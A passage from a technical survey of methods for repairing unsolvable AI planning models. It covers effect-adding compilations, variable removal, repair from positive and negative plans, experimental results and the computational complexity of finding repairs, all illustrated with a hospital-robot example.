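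Action schemas make the trick a little harder, because an effect can normally mention only the action's parameters, but they don't prevent it. In the bartending domain, the parameters of the action clean-shot include a glass and a drink, so an editor could make the action fill the glass with the finished cocktail. A method that edits actions without further guidance therefore has to forbid or penalize some edits.

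### Adding the effects that somebody forgot

Gragera and colleagues do both. They assume that the modeller left out some effects (facts an action makes true or false) but got everything else right, so their method can add effects to an action but cannot remove them or change preconditions. Its only inputs are the domain model and one unsolvable task. If the real fault is a superfluous precondition, as in change 5, the method can only compensate by adding an effect, as in change 7.

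Like Göbelbecker and colleagues, they compile the repair problem into an ordinary planning task. The edits cannot all come first this time, because the planner has to see what an action lacks at the moment when it uses the action. Each original action therefore becomes a sequence of up to three stages:

1. The planner applies the action as written. This sets a flag, `open`, which blocks all other original actions.
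2. If the action lacks an effect, a fix operator links a new predicate to it, and a second operator makes the corresponding fact true or false in the current state. A predicate is a fact with its objects left open, such as "clean" without saying what is clean.
3. A close operator clears the flag and marks the action as checked.

Once an action is checked, the planner can no longer link new predicates to it. Without this rule, an action could behave one way early in the plan and gain an extra effect later. Gragera and colleagues also turn the predicates into objects, so that they don't need a separate repair operator for every predicate. The fact "shot01 is clean" becomes "the one-place predicate *clean* holds of shot01", and one operator can then add any one-place fact.

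One plan for the compiled hospital task has these steps: call, link gel to call, make gel true, close call, disinfect, close disinfect, enter, close enter. The linking step corresponds to change 6.

The proof that the compiled task always has a solution assumes that the planner has already applied an action. If the hospital model had no call action, the planner could not apply either of the other two, and adding effects would not help. The assumption about forgotten effects rules out this case, because the intended model is then solvable and differs from the broken one only in its effects. If a task is broken in some other way, adding effects may not make it solvable.

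### Pricing the repairs

Nothing so far makes change 8 worse than any other repair. Gragera and colleagues address this with action costs, which they set by experiment and kept the same for every domain. The original actions have zero cost.

| Step in the repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Link a first new predicate to an action | 30 |
| The same, when the action already deletes a fact with that predicate | 50 |
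| Link a further predicate to an action already repaired | 250 |
| The same, when the action already deletes a fact with that predicate | 450 |
| Use a repair to make a goal fact true | 150 extra |
| Close a repaired action, each time the plan uses it | 5 |

The extra penalty for adding goal facts is meant to stop the free-editing trick. Adding a predicate that the action already deletes also carries an extra penalty, because such an effect is often a contradiction. For example, filling a glass makes it no longer clean, so the same action should not also make it clean. Gragera and colleagues could not forbid these edits outright, because a drive action has to delete the truck's old position and add a new one, and both use the same predicate. The large penalty for repairing the same action a second time stops the planner from adding every missing effect to whichever action it can use first.

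In the hospital, changes 6 and 7 each cost 35, and change 8 costs 185. The method will therefore never return change 8, the teleporting phone call, but it ranks a nurse who brings gel and a nurse who wipes the robot down equally. It also doesn't minimize the number of edits. Five repairs to five different actions, each used once, cost 175 in total, so the planner would choose them over a single edit that supplies the goal for 185.

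Deleting a fact also carries an extra penalty. If a precondition requires that a path not be blocked, Gragera and colleagues would rather have the planner find another path than make the obstacle disappear. They tested this on Tidybot, a domain in which some facts must be deleted before the robot can reach its goals, and the planner mostly added deleting effects only when it could not avoid them.

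### How often the deleted effect came back

The experiments on excuses did not measure how often the method identified the missing fact. Gragera and colleagues measured how often their method identified missing effects. They took seven planning-competition domains, generated ten tasks for each, and deleted between one and four random effects from the actions, checking that each deletion made the task unsolvable. In Blocksworld they could not always find enough effects to delete, which left 278 broken tasks in total. The planner, again Fast Downward, had 30 minutes per task.

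The optimal search found a repair for 153 of the 278 tasks (55 percent), and the satisficing search found one for 249 (90 percent). About half of the optimal search's repairs took less than three seconds to find, as did two thirds of the satisficing search's.

The test with a single deleted effect is the clearest because a method either puts the effect back or doesn't. The counts below follow from the published coverage and recall figures. "Restored" means the repair put the right predicate back on the right action.

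| Domain (number of actions) | Optimal: solved, of 10 | Optimal: restored | Satisficing: solved, of 10 | Satisficing: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport (3) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Blocksworld (4) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Satellite (5) | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Childsnack (6) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Goldminer (7) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Rovers (9) | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Barman (12) | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| All | 46 | 33 | 66 | 49 |

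Each search restored the missing effect in a little under three quarters of the tasks it solved, which is impressive for a method given only one broken task. The method was almost always right in the domains with three to six actions, but wrong more often than not in the three larger ones. More actions mean more places where a missing effect could plausibly go. When the satisficing search missed, it often chose the right predicate but the wrong action. It scores 56 of 66 if those cases are counted too.

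When four effects were missing, the optimal search recovered about 49 percent of them on average in the tasks it solved, and the satisficing search recovered about 58 percent. The satisficing search also tended to add effects that had not been deleted.

The costs fail to prevent the free-editing trick when a modeller has forgotten how the goal is achieved, as in Goldminer. Its tasks have a single goal fact with no arguments, and the random deletions mostly remove the effect that achieves it. Some repair then has to supply the goal, so the surcharge is unavoidable, and the lowest-cost plan adds the goal to the effects of a convenient action and ignores whatever else is broken. With four effects missing, the optimal search restored 5 percent of them.

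These scores are lenient because the fix operator records the predicate and the action but not which of the action's objects the predicate applies to. A repair that links *at* to a drive action counts as correct whether the truck ends up at its destination or back where it started, so the modeller still has to specify the location.

In another respect, the published figures may be too strict. Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia (2019), in *Learning action models with minimal observability*, object to scoring a model by its textual distance from a reference, because a model can be written differently and still behave correctly. Some of the repairs counted as wrong might have been good descriptions of the same domain, but we can't tell from the figures.

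### One task is thin evidence

Gragera and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback, which is that a repair can fit the one task it came from and be useless for others. Suppose the hospital has a second task in which the robot only has to get clean, again with no gel in the hall. Changes 6 and 7 both make this task solvable, but change 8 does not. Of those two, only change 6 also works for a third task, in which somebody wants gel in the hall.

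Gragera and Muise (2024) build on this idea in *One Repair to Rule Them All*. They compute a repair for each task separately, then search for one repaired domain model under which every task has a plan. The modeller still has to know that all these tasks ought to be solvable. If the hospital has no way of getting gel into the hall, including the third task only makes a false model more likely.

Recorded executions of the system can provide more evidence. FAMA, a method by Aineto and colleagues, learns whole action models from them. Earlier learning systems needed recordings that included every action, but FAMA can work from only the first and last states. It too compiles the learning problem into a planning task, in which some operators write preconditions and effects into the actions and others check the result against the recordings.

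FAMA can also start from a partly finished model. Bercher and colleagues point out that repairing an unsolvable task is then a special case, in which the initial state is the first observation, the goal is the last, and FAMA has to complete the actions so that some plan connects them. They say FAMA can only add preconditions and effects to the model it receives. Aineto and colleagues describe a way to correct a finished model, but use it to measure how far the model is from one that explains the recordings.

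Two states are very little to learn from. A single action can explain the recording perfectly by deleting every fact that disappeared between them and adding every fact that appeared, provided its parameters cover the objects involved. Such an action can satisfy all three of FAMA's rules, which are that an action may delete only facts it requires, may not add facts it requires, and may not add and delete the same fact. Preventing this takes more recordings, or recordings that include information from between the two states. FAMA also assumes that the recordings contain no errors, so a goal used as the last observation has to be one that the real system can reach.

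### Choosing from a stock of ready-made actions

Another way to prevent absurd edits is to leave the existing actions unchanged and add only actions that somebody has already written. *On the revision of planning tasks* (Herzig, Menezes and colleagues, 2014) assumes a stock of possible actions, of which the planner can currently use only some. The repair adds as few of the others as possible.

They reduce this to a change of the initial state. Every action *a* in the stock gets an extra precondition *u*ₐ, meaning "*a* is available", which no action can change. At the start, *u*ₐ is true for the actions already in use and false for the rest. Adding an action to the model then means making its *u*ₐ true in the initial state. If the hospital's stock contained an action for using an ultraviolet lamp, which needs at-hall and adds clean, making that action's *u*ₐ true would alone make the errand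 possible.

The free-editing trick now works only if the stock contains a teleporting action. But as Herzig and colleagues acknowledge, adding actions may not make the task solvable, since the stock may contain nothing useful. The method also can't correct a faulty action, except by adding a corrected copy from the stock.

Their main interest was logical. Theories of belief change describe how to alter a description as little as possible so that a new statement becomes true, but the usual operations accept only plain statements such as "the door is open". A repair needs a statement about what would happen, namely that some sequence of actions would lead to the goal. Herzig and colleagues therefore moved to a dynamic logic, a logic that can talk about the results of running programs. Its simplest programs set one fact to true or false, and larger programs run smaller ones in order, choose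 between them or repeat them. In this logic, a task with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is solvable exactly when the following formula holds in the initial state:

⟨(*a*₁ ∪ … ∪ *a*ₙ)\*⟩ *G*

In words: choose any of the actions, repeat as often as you like, and *G* can be true at the end. The repair is itself a program. It picks a number *m*, checks that no initial state with fewer than *m* changed facts would make this formula true, changes *m* facts, and then tests the formula. (For a repair of the actions, the only facts it may change are the *u*ₐ.)

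The paper defines a smallest repair exactly, with one framework for changes to the initial state, the goal and the set of actions. The framework is not a practical tool, since the paper contains no experiments and Bercher and colleagues know of no implementation. They consider adding whole actions closer to model learning than to repair.

### Adding missing steps to a task hierarchy

In hierarchical planning, the modeller defines methods as well as actions. Methods are recipes that break a large task into smaller ones until only executable actions are left. A sequence of actions counts as a plan only if the methods can produce it. A task can therefore be unsolvable even though some sequence of actions would achieve the desired result, because the methods cannot produce that sequence.

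Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences*, repair such tasks by adding steps to the hierarchical task network (HTN) methods while keeping every step that the experts wrote. In their example, a parcel has to go from a warehouse in one city to a shop in another. The method for air transport is to load the plane, fly it to the destination and unload it. If the plane is not where the parcel is, the first step fails. A planner that may insert actions from outside the method fixes this by adding a flight to the parcel's location before loading.

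It is harder to decide which method should include the extra flight. It could go in the method for air transport or in a larger one for shipping between cities, and the plan works either way. Xiao and colleagues ask the experts to group the methods by how likely each is to be incomplete. Their program then chooses the repair that changes the fewest methods in the most trusted group, breaking ties by the number changed in the next most trusted group, and so on.

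They compared the approach with HTN-MAKER, an established learner of such methods, on three domains and report that theirs was better at solving new tasks. According to Bercher and colleagues, it is the only known approach to repairing unsolvable hierarchical tasks when no plan is given.

The inserted steps are existing actions with unchanged preconditions and effects, so the repair cannot make anything teleport. For the same reason, the approach could not help the hospital robot, which has no sequence of actions to insert. It also treats every gap in a recipe as an oversight, so if the airline had left out repositioning flights on purpose, the program would insert them anyway.

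### Removing facts from the whole model

Gragera and colleagues only add effects, whereas Welt and colleagues only remove variables. Given only an unsolvable task, Welt and colleagues look for the smallest set of variables whose removal makes it solvable. Removing a variable deletes it from the initial state and from every action's preconditions and effects. They never remove a variable that appears in the goal.

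When the variables are true-or-false facts, the hospital task has two smallest corrections. Removing gel leaves a disinfect action that works without gel, as in change 4. Removing clean lets the robot enter in any condition, as in change 5, and leaves disinfect with no effect. Each correction removes one variable, so the method may return either.

Because no action can gain an effect, only the first half of the free-editing trick, removing preconditions, is available. But removing a variable is much less targeted than an atomic repair. If the same model had an operating theatre that also admits only clean robots, removing clean would let robots that aren't clean in there too, although the task never required the robot to go there. Welt and colleagues acknowledge that atomic repairs give more precise results, and suggest weighting the variables so that removing some is penalized more than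 removing others.

A simple way to find the smallest set is to try all sets of one variable, then all sets of two, and so on, using a planner to check whether each reduced task has a plan. With 20 removable variables there are 616,666 sets of ten or fewer, so this is only practical for small corrections.

Welt and colleagues use failed attempts to rule out many sets of variables at once. Removing more variables can never make a solvable task unsolvable, so if the task is still unsolvable after removing a set *H*, removing any subset of *H* fails too. Any correction must therefore contain at least one removable variable outside *H*, and a larger *H* leaves fewer such variables to consider.

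In the hospital, the removable facts are at-hall, gel, clean and called. The procedure might run as follows:

1. Start with *H* empty. The task is unsolvable.
2. Enlarge *H* for as long as the task stays unsolvable. Removing at-hall doesn't help, and neither does removing called as well. Removing gel too makes the task solvable, so stop at *H* = {at-hall, called}.
3. Conclude that every correction contains gel or clean.
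4. Pick a smallest set that meets this condition, say {gel}, and test it. The task is solvable, so {gel} is a smallest correction.

If the test in step 4 had failed, the program would have enlarged the failed set in the same way, added a second condition, and looked for a smallest set that meets both. A set that meets every condition is called a hitting set. The answer is a smallest possible correction, because any correction must meet all the conditions found so far and no smaller set does.

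Welt and colleagues compared the two procedures on modified tasks from a 2016 competition on detecting unsolvability. They report 475 tasks, but the rows of their results add up to 388. Of these, the hitting-set method solved 329 within 2,000 seconds each, and plain enumeration solved 50. On sliding-tile puzzles, where the corrections averaged 11 variables, the hitting-set method solved 57 of 58 tasks with about 93 planner calls per task, and enumeration solved none. Enumeration found no corrections larger than about size 12, although it was sometimes faster on very small ones.

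So the method is fast, but the experiments don't show whether it removed the right variables. Welt and colleagues say that the competition tasks, which are hard by design, do not necessarily resemble the mistakes people make, and they know of no collection of real modelling errors to use instead. In any case, correcting 11 out of 20 variables would leave a modeller with little of the original model to recognise.

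### Locating the cause without repairing it

Removing variables can also explain a failure without proposing a repair, as in Sreedharan and colleagues' work on abstraction. One approach, as Bercher and colleagues describe it, is to find the simplest version of the task that is still unsolvable, so that a person has less to read when searching for the error. In the hospital we can drop at-hall and called, which leaves three facts: disinfect turns gel into clean, enter turns clean into at-ward, and there is no gel. Dropping anything more, apart from the goal itself, would make the task solvable. Gragera and colleagues mention a related technique that takes a simplified, solvable version of the task, finds the subgoals that every plan for it must achieve, and identifies which of them cannot be reached in the original. If we drop gel from the model, every plan has to make the robot clean, but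 in the original the robot cannot get clean. This reveals the ward's hygiene rule, which an excuse leaves out.

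## Repairing the actions to fit plans known to work or fail

When the only input is an unsolvable task, a method has to find a plan and a repair at the same time. But often somebody already knows a plan. For example, a nurse who watches the hospital robot every morning might report that it calls, disinfects itself and rolls into the ward. If that sequence is not a valid plan in the model, the model contains an error, and the repair only has to make those three steps work.

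Such a positive plan makes the repair easier to compute, because testing a candidate takes a single pass through the steps. Welt and colleagues have no plan, so they need a planner for every test. Bercher and colleagues note that the problem also falls into a lower complexity class, and that the plan gives the modeller more explicit control over the repair. In the hospital, five single edits to the actions make the task solvable (changes 4 to 8), but only changes 4 and 6 make the plan *call, disinfect, enter* work. Change 8, the teleporting phone call, doesn't help because *disinfect* would still lack gel.

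### Finding the smallest repair for a given plan

In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023) compare a positive plan to a test case that a programmer expects a program to pass. They look for the fewest atomic repairs that make the plan work. Without the requirement to use the fewest repairs, the free-editing trick would work here too.

In the simplest version of the method, preconditions can only require facts to be true. Three kinds of edit can then help the plan: dropping a precondition, adding a fact to those an action makes true, and removing a fact from those it makes false. Any other edit, such as a new precondition, can only get in the way. The program works in rounds:

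1. Apply the current candidate repair to the model. In the first round the candidate is empty.
2. Simulate the plan from the initial state. If every step runs and the goal holds at the end, return the candidate.
3. Otherwise, find the first step that cannot run and pick a fact that it lacks.
4. List all the atomic repairs that could solve this. The failing step could stop requiring the fact, an earlier step could add it, or an earlier step could stop deleting it. The list goes back only as far as the last step that deletes the fact, because anything added before then would be lost.
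5. Choose a smallest set of repairs that includes at least one from every list so far, and start again.

Every working repair must contain something from each list, so the first candidate that works is a smallest possible repair. The hitting-set method of Welt and colleagues works the same way. The idea comes from diagnosis, and Lin and colleagues treat each possible repair as a part that may be faulty.

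Their own example has a four-step plan, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃. At the start only *l* is true, and the goal is *z*.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | *l* | *q* | *r* |
| a₂ | *f*, *q* | *r* | nothing |
| a₃ | *f*, *r* | *z* | nothing |

| Round | Candidate | First failure | New list (at least one of these is needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a₂ lacks *f* | a₂ stops needing *f*; a₁ adds *f* |
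| 2 | a₂ stops needing *f* | a₃ lacks *f* (and *r*) | a₃ stops needing *f*; a₁ adds *f*; a₂ adds *f* |
| 3 | a₁ adds *f* | a₃ lacks *r* | a₃ stops needing *r*; a₁ stops deleting *r*; a₁ adds *r* |
| 4 | a₁ adds *f* and stops deleting *r* | none | |

In round 2 the program could equally have tried the other entry on the first list. In round 3 it has to choose "a₁ adds *f*", the only edit on both lists. Dropping each missing precondition as it came up would take three edits instead of two.

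Some repairs are unavailable with action schemas because an added effect may mention only the schema's own parameters. In a version of the example with objects, the plan applies a₁ to one object, but a₂ needs a missing fact about a different object, so no effect added to a₁ can make that fact true. The smallest repair then has three edits.

Actions may also require a fact to be false, so adding an effect to enable one step can block another. A larger repair may therefore fail where a smaller one worked. Lin and colleagues handle this with conditional lists, which require a repair that includes certain edits to also include at least one of certain others. They can also repair one domain model against plans for several tasks by collecting lists from all the plans.

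### Tests with planted errors

For their experiments, Lin and colleagues took 38 domains from the Fast Downward collection and damaged 10, 30 or 50 percent of the action schemas in each. They gave each damaged schema one error, either an extra precondition, an extra effect or a missing effect. They generated the positive plans by running Fast Downward on the tasks.

The main set has 5,460 pairs, each consisting of a flawed domain and a plan. The program found an optimal repair within half a second for all but one pair, which took more than a second. Another 243 cases required fitting plans for several tasks at once and took longer on average.

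Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot later ran the same program on 4,655 of these pairs, using one processor core and a 60-second limit, and it solved 4,623. Their own method gives each precondition and each possible effect a switch, then uses a constraint solver to check whether the plan can work with no edits, then one, then two, and so on. It solved 4,648 pairs but was slower on 88 percent of them.

They also found that 1,499 of the pairs, about a third of the tests, needed no repair because the plan still worked in the damaged domain. The program only had to confirm that these plans ran. A positive plan cannot reveal an error that doesn't affect it, such as a missing effect in an action it never uses.

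When the program had one plan, 72.63 percent of the repairs it returned undid a planted error. When it had several, 76.43 percent did. Lin and colleagues advise against judging the method by these figures. They argue that a modeller with a real mistake does not know where it is and can only decide whether a suggested repair is preferable. They want the modeller to forbid implausible repairs and run the program again, and the program is fast enough for this to be practical. They have since built the program into a plug-in for the editor Visual Studio Code.

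The figures still seem relevant to that way of working, because about a quarter of the suggestions left the planted errors in place and changed something else. Each of these suggestions makes the plan work, so a modeller who accepts one may believe the problem is solved.

### What the method takes for granted

Suppose the positive plan for the hospital is *disinfect*, *enter*. The first step fails because there is no gel. No earlier step could have supplied it, so the list's only entry is to drop gel from the preconditions of *disinfect* (change 4). If the plan is instead *call*, *disinfect*, *enter*, the list has two entries, because *call* could also be changed to supply the gel (change 6). Either edit makes the plan work, and the program may return either.

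Suppose the dispenser is full but a sensor missed it. The sequence disinfect, enter works in this hospital, so it is a correct positive plan. The right correction is change 1, but the method doesn't edit the initial state, so it has to return change 4. This removes the need for gel from the domain model's disinfect action, which every task shares. When the dispenser does run out, the planner will still send the robot to disinfect itself.

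The method holds the initial state, the goal and the plan fixed, so every error in them carries over into the repair. If the nurse forgets to mention the call, the plan is again "disinfect, enter" and the repair is again change 4. The plan must also be one that the hospital allows. If somebody once saw an unwashed robot enter the ward and reports "enter" as a plan that works, the only possible repair is change 5, which removes the hygiene requirement.

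Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot suggest extending their switches to the initial state and the goal. In the sensor example, the solver could then return change 1, but it could equally return change 4, since each is a single edit.

### Plans that must fail

Positive plans show where a model is too strict, but they are of little use when it is too permissive, because a model with too few preconditions still accepts every plan that should work. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds negative plans, which the flawed model accepts although they fail in the real world. In robotics, for example, a planner may produce a plan in which an arm picks up a block that it has no room to reach.

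For each negative plan, the user also names the action that fails. Lin and colleagues consider this reasonable because a simulator or robot usually shows which step went wrong. In the repaired model, the plan must run up to that action and fail there. The program can now also add preconditions.

The loop stays the same, but the lists for negative plans work differently. If a step before the named action fails under the current candidate, the program treats the steps before the named action as a positive plan and lists repairs that would make them run. If the named action itself can run, the program lists edits that could stop it:

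- For a fact that the action needs and that is true at that point, an earlier step could stop adding it or start deleting it.
- For a fact that the action doesn't need yet, the action could start to require it. If the fact happens to be true at that point, this isn't enough on its own, and a later round has to find an edit that makes it false.

Suppose the nurse in the hospital example adds that disinfect fails if the robot has not called first. The positive plan is call, disinfect, enter, and the negative plan is disinfect, enter, with disinfect as the failing action. The positive plan gives the same list as before, change 4 or change 6. If the program tries change 4, disinfect works without a call, but in the negative plan it must fail. Requiring gel again would undo change 4, so the program records a conditional list: if disinfect stops needing gel, it must start to need clean, at-ward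 or called. This list leaves out edits that would require a fact to be false. The smallest set that satisfies both lists is change 6 alone, and it works.

Another repair uses two edits, removing the precondition `gel` from `disinfect` and adding the precondition `called`. This repair would be correct if the nurse answered the call with an ultraviolet lamp instead of gel. The two plans are consistent with either explanation, and the program picks the one with gel because it requires one fewer edit.

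Naming the wrong action changes the repair. Suppose the nurse gives the same negative plan but names enter as the step that fails. Disinfect must then work without a call, and enter must fail. The smallest repair has two edits, which remove gel from the preconditions of disinfect and add called to those of enter. In the repaired model, a robot must call before entering the ward, but nobody brings gel.

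By the 2025 definition, the sequence *disinfect, enter* isn't strictly a negative plan, because the broken model already rejects it. It is included only to keep a repair from making it work. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, who give language models the same kinds of input, define negative plans more broadly as any sequences considered undesirable. These include plans that would work physically but break a rule, such as *enter* on its own.

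Positive and negative plans can contradict each other. If the sensor always misses the gel, the robot's plan "disinfect, enter" may succeed on Monday, when the dispenser is full, and fail on Tuesday, when it is empty. The recorded initial state is the same on both days, so no change to the actions can explain both results. Lin and colleagues warn that their algorithm does not terminate if no repair exists, so in this case it would run forever without reporting that the recorded state is wrong.

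### How much negative plans help

To test the method, Lin and colleagues planted errors in 15 domains. They made a fifth of the action schemas too permissive, for example by deleting a precondition, and then a randomly chosen fifth too strict, for example by adding one. To get both plans known to work and plans known to fail, they used a planner to find sequences that worked in one version of a domain but not in the other. They compared the new method with the 2023 method, which used only the positive plans. Because a domain can have several smallest repairs, they ran each method five times and averaged the results.

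Precision is the share of suggested edits that fix a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the edits fix. The table shows seven of the domains, and the last row gives averages calculated from the published figures for all 15.

| Domain | Positive and negative plans | Precision, both kinds | Precision, positive only | Recall, both kinds | Recall, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
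| Sokoban | 2 and 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tetris | 5 and 10 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Freecell | 62 and 120 | 73% | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| Logistics (2000) | 28 and 2 | 50% | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Slitherlink | 1 and 4 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Thoughtful | 15 and 2 | 53% | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Woodworking (2008) | 30 and 10 | 17% | 7% | 20% | 7% |
| Average of 15 domains | | 67% | 70% | 44% | 26% |

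Negative plans raised recall in every domain except Slitherlink, partly because positive plans could not reveal the errors that made the models too permissive, which were about half of all errors. Without negative plans, recall did not exceed 50 percent in any domain.

The results for precision are less convincing. Lin and colleagues write that it was higher with negative plans in more than half of the domains, but in their table it was higher in five, equal in three and lower in seven. They attribute the lower values to randomness in the program that picks the smallest sets. Another reason may be that a failed step identifies the action that lacks a precondition, but often many different preconditions would have blocked it.

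Even with both kinds of plan, the method missed more than half of the planted errors on average. In Freecell it missed 45 percent of them despite having 182 plans of about 40 steps each, more than most modellers would write by hand.

The method did much better on three domains that Lin and colleagues damaged by hand to imitate problems in robotics. In one version of Blocksworld, they removed the condition that a block must be clear before a robot hand can pick it up. Given both positive and negative plans, the method found exactly the planted errors in all three domains. Without negative plans, it found no errors in two of them, where the damaged model still accepted every correct plan. This was an easier test than random damage to many actions, because each domain had a single fact missing in a few places.

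Adding negative plans also slowed the search, because the program must consider many possible preconditions. It still repaired almost all the randomly damaged domains within 100 seconds, and many in under ten.

A simulator can supply negative plans automatically. Bercher and colleagues describe a method by Sreedharan and Katz that starts with a permissive model, generates a variety of plans from it and runs them in a simulator. When a plan fails, the method adds preconditions or removes effects, while keeping the model consistent with the steps that have worked. The method only catches failures that the simulator can reproduce, so if the simulator doesn't model infection control, the method won't learn that a robot must be washed before it enters the ward.

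### Plans with gaps

People often remember only part of a plan. The nurse may know that the robot calls somebody before it disinfects itself, but not whom. Bavandpour, Lauer and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with lifted test plans, which may contain variables in place of objects. The repaired model has to accept the plan for at least one way of replacing the variables with objects. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot explain that this lets users concentrate on the critical parts of a plan.

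The method of Bavandpour and colleagues builds the plan one step at a time. Each point in its search consists of the plan's first few steps, with their objects filled in, and a repair that makes those steps work. The search ends when one of these partial plans becomes a complete plan that reaches the goal.

This becomes slow when many objects are missing. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot compared the method with their own on 440 plans of up to 15 steps, with a 15-minute limit. They replaced a third, two thirds or all of the objects with variables.

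| Method | A third open | Two thirds open | All open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavandpour and colleagues, complete search | 275 | 197 | 102 |
| Bavandpour and colleagues, faster but incomplete search | 288 | 287 | 202 |
| Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot | 440 | 440 | 437 |

The constraint method needs no special treatment for gaps, since an unknown object is another variable for the solver to fill in. It also requires gaps with the same name to be filled by the same object. The older method fills every gap independently, so a plan to load some truck *t* and then drive *t* to the depot could be satisfied by loading one truck and driving another. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot dropped the same-object requirement from their own method to make the comparison fair, and found that restoring it made the solver slightly faster.

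Leaving gaps in a plan also gives the modeller less control over the repair. The more ways there are to fill the gaps, the more likely it is that one of them already works in the model, or would work after an edit the modeller never intended. In these tests, 207 of the 440 plans needed no repair.

In 2025, Gragera and colleagues extended their planning compilation, which adds missing effects to actions, to accept any number of observed actions, so whole steps of a plan can be missing. They report better repairs and generally strong performance compared with earlier repair and learning methods.

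In the hospital example, a single observation could decide between two repairs. Without observations, a nurse who brings gel (change 6) and a nurse who wipes the robot down (change 7) have the same repair cost. If somebody has seen the robot disinfect itself, the plan must contain that action. Change 7 is then not enough, because the robot would still have no gel for disinfecting. Change 6 becomes the lowest-cost repair, and nobody has to describe the rest of the plan.

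A known plan can also help repair a task hierarchy. Lin, Höller and Bercher published a method in 2024 that adds the fewest actions to the recipes so that they can produce the given plan. Bercher and colleagues point out that the method does not yet handle variables and assumes the plan's steps can already run. It could therefore add a forgotten disinfect step to a recipe for ward visits, but it could not fix the disinfect action itself.

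### What a list of plans cannot express

The rule "never enter before disinfecting" forbids infinitely many action sequences, such as ⟨enter⟩, ⟨call, enter⟩ and ⟨call, call, enter⟩. A list of negative plans can include only some of them.

Suppose the modeller has forgotten to make `clean` a precondition of `enter`, and supplies `enter` as a negative plan. Making `enter` require any fact that is false at the start would block this plan. A repair might therefore make it require `called`, and the robot could then phone a nurse and enter unwashed. Adding `call, enter` as another negative plan rules out this repair, but `enter` could still require `gel`, which would let an unwashed robot in whenever the dispenser is full. To rule that out too, the modeller needs a second task in which there is gel in the hall.

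In principle, a finite list is always enough, because there are only finitely many ways to edit a model and each bad one needs only one counterexample to rule it out. But the modeller would have to think of all the counterexamples, and even the 45 possible edits to the hospital's actions can be combined in about 35 trillion ways.

A regular expression can state the whole rule in one line:

call\* ( disinfect (call ∪ disinfect ∪ enter)\* )?

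This constraint allows any number of calls, then optionally a disinfect step, after which anything may follow. Bercher and colleagues suggest constraints of this kind for model repair, along with formulas in linear temporal logic, which describe how facts may change over time. Some planners already enforce such formulas by choosing only actions that comply, but this leaves the actions unchanged. A repair would have to change the actions' preconditions and effects so that no plan could break the rule. Pozanco and colleagues do this for rules that forbid a state.

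## How hard it is to find a repair

The hospital task is so small that we can find a repair by trying all 55 single edits (45 to the actions, five to the initial state and five to the goal) and running a planner after each one. This soon becomes impractical for larger models, because each additional possible edit doubles the number of combinations and a single run of the planner can take exponentially long. Complexity theory studies whether a faster method could exist. It sorts yes-or-no questions by the time or memory that a program needs for the hardest inputs of a given size, so we rephrase "find the smallest repair" as "is there a repair with at most *k* edits?"

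Without the limit *k*, the question is often trivial. If any edit to the actions is allowed, the free-editing trick repairs every task that has at least one action.

### Four levels of difficulty

A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's size and the checking time grow at most polynomially with the input, for instance with its square, instead of doubling with every additional fact. Finding the proof may still take very long. To check a claim that two particular edits make the plan *call, disinfect, enter* work, we can apply the edits and simulate the three steps.

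The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that a quick test succeeds for every *y*?" One example is whether some repair ensures that every ten-step sequence without a disinfect step fails. Even a proposed repair is hard to check, because the number of sequences to test grows exponentially with their length.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is one of them. A task with 30 facts has about a billion possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them, so it may be too long to write down. But a program that guesses the plan one step at a time only has to store the current state and the number of steps so far.

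A question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class can be translated into it quickly, which is called a reduction. Complete questions are the hardest in their class. Plan existence is PSPACE-complete. NP is contained in Σ₂ᵖ, which is contained in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

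### Why unlimited new objects make excuses undecidable

An excuse may add objects to the initial state. Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that if an excuse may add any number of objects, and the actions are schemas with variables, no program can always decide whether an excuse exists.

Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into cells. They describe a planning task in which the new objects serve as the cells. Any plan must start with an action that checks that the cells are empty and form a proper tape. The other actions simulate the machine's steps, and the goal is that the machine has stopped. If the machine stops, it has used finitely many cells, so an excuse can supply them. If it never stops, no number of cells makes the task solvable. A program that could decide whether an excuse exists would therefore solve the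 halting problem.

Göbelbecker and colleagues remark that an excuse with an unlimited number of new objects would not be very intuitive. If the number of new objects may grow only polynomially with the size of the task, deciding whether an excuse exists is exactly as hard as planning. The problem is then PSPACE-complete for plain facts and actions. For schemas with variables, it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, because a few schemas can stand for exponentially many ordinary actions.

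To show that excuses are at least as hard as planning, they take any planning task and add a new fact, say *power*, to the preconditions of every action. They then make two copies of the task, one with the power off at the start and one with it on. The original task is solvable exactly if the "off" copy has an excuse and the "on" copy has none:

- If the original is solvable, turning the power on is an excuse for the "off" copy. The "on" copy already has a plan, so by definition it has no excuse.
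- If the original is unsolvable, some other change to the initial state may help. The "on" copy then has an excuse. If no change helps, neither copy has one.

(This assumes the goal is not true from the start, which is easy to check.) We can therefore answer any question about plans by asking two questions about excuses.

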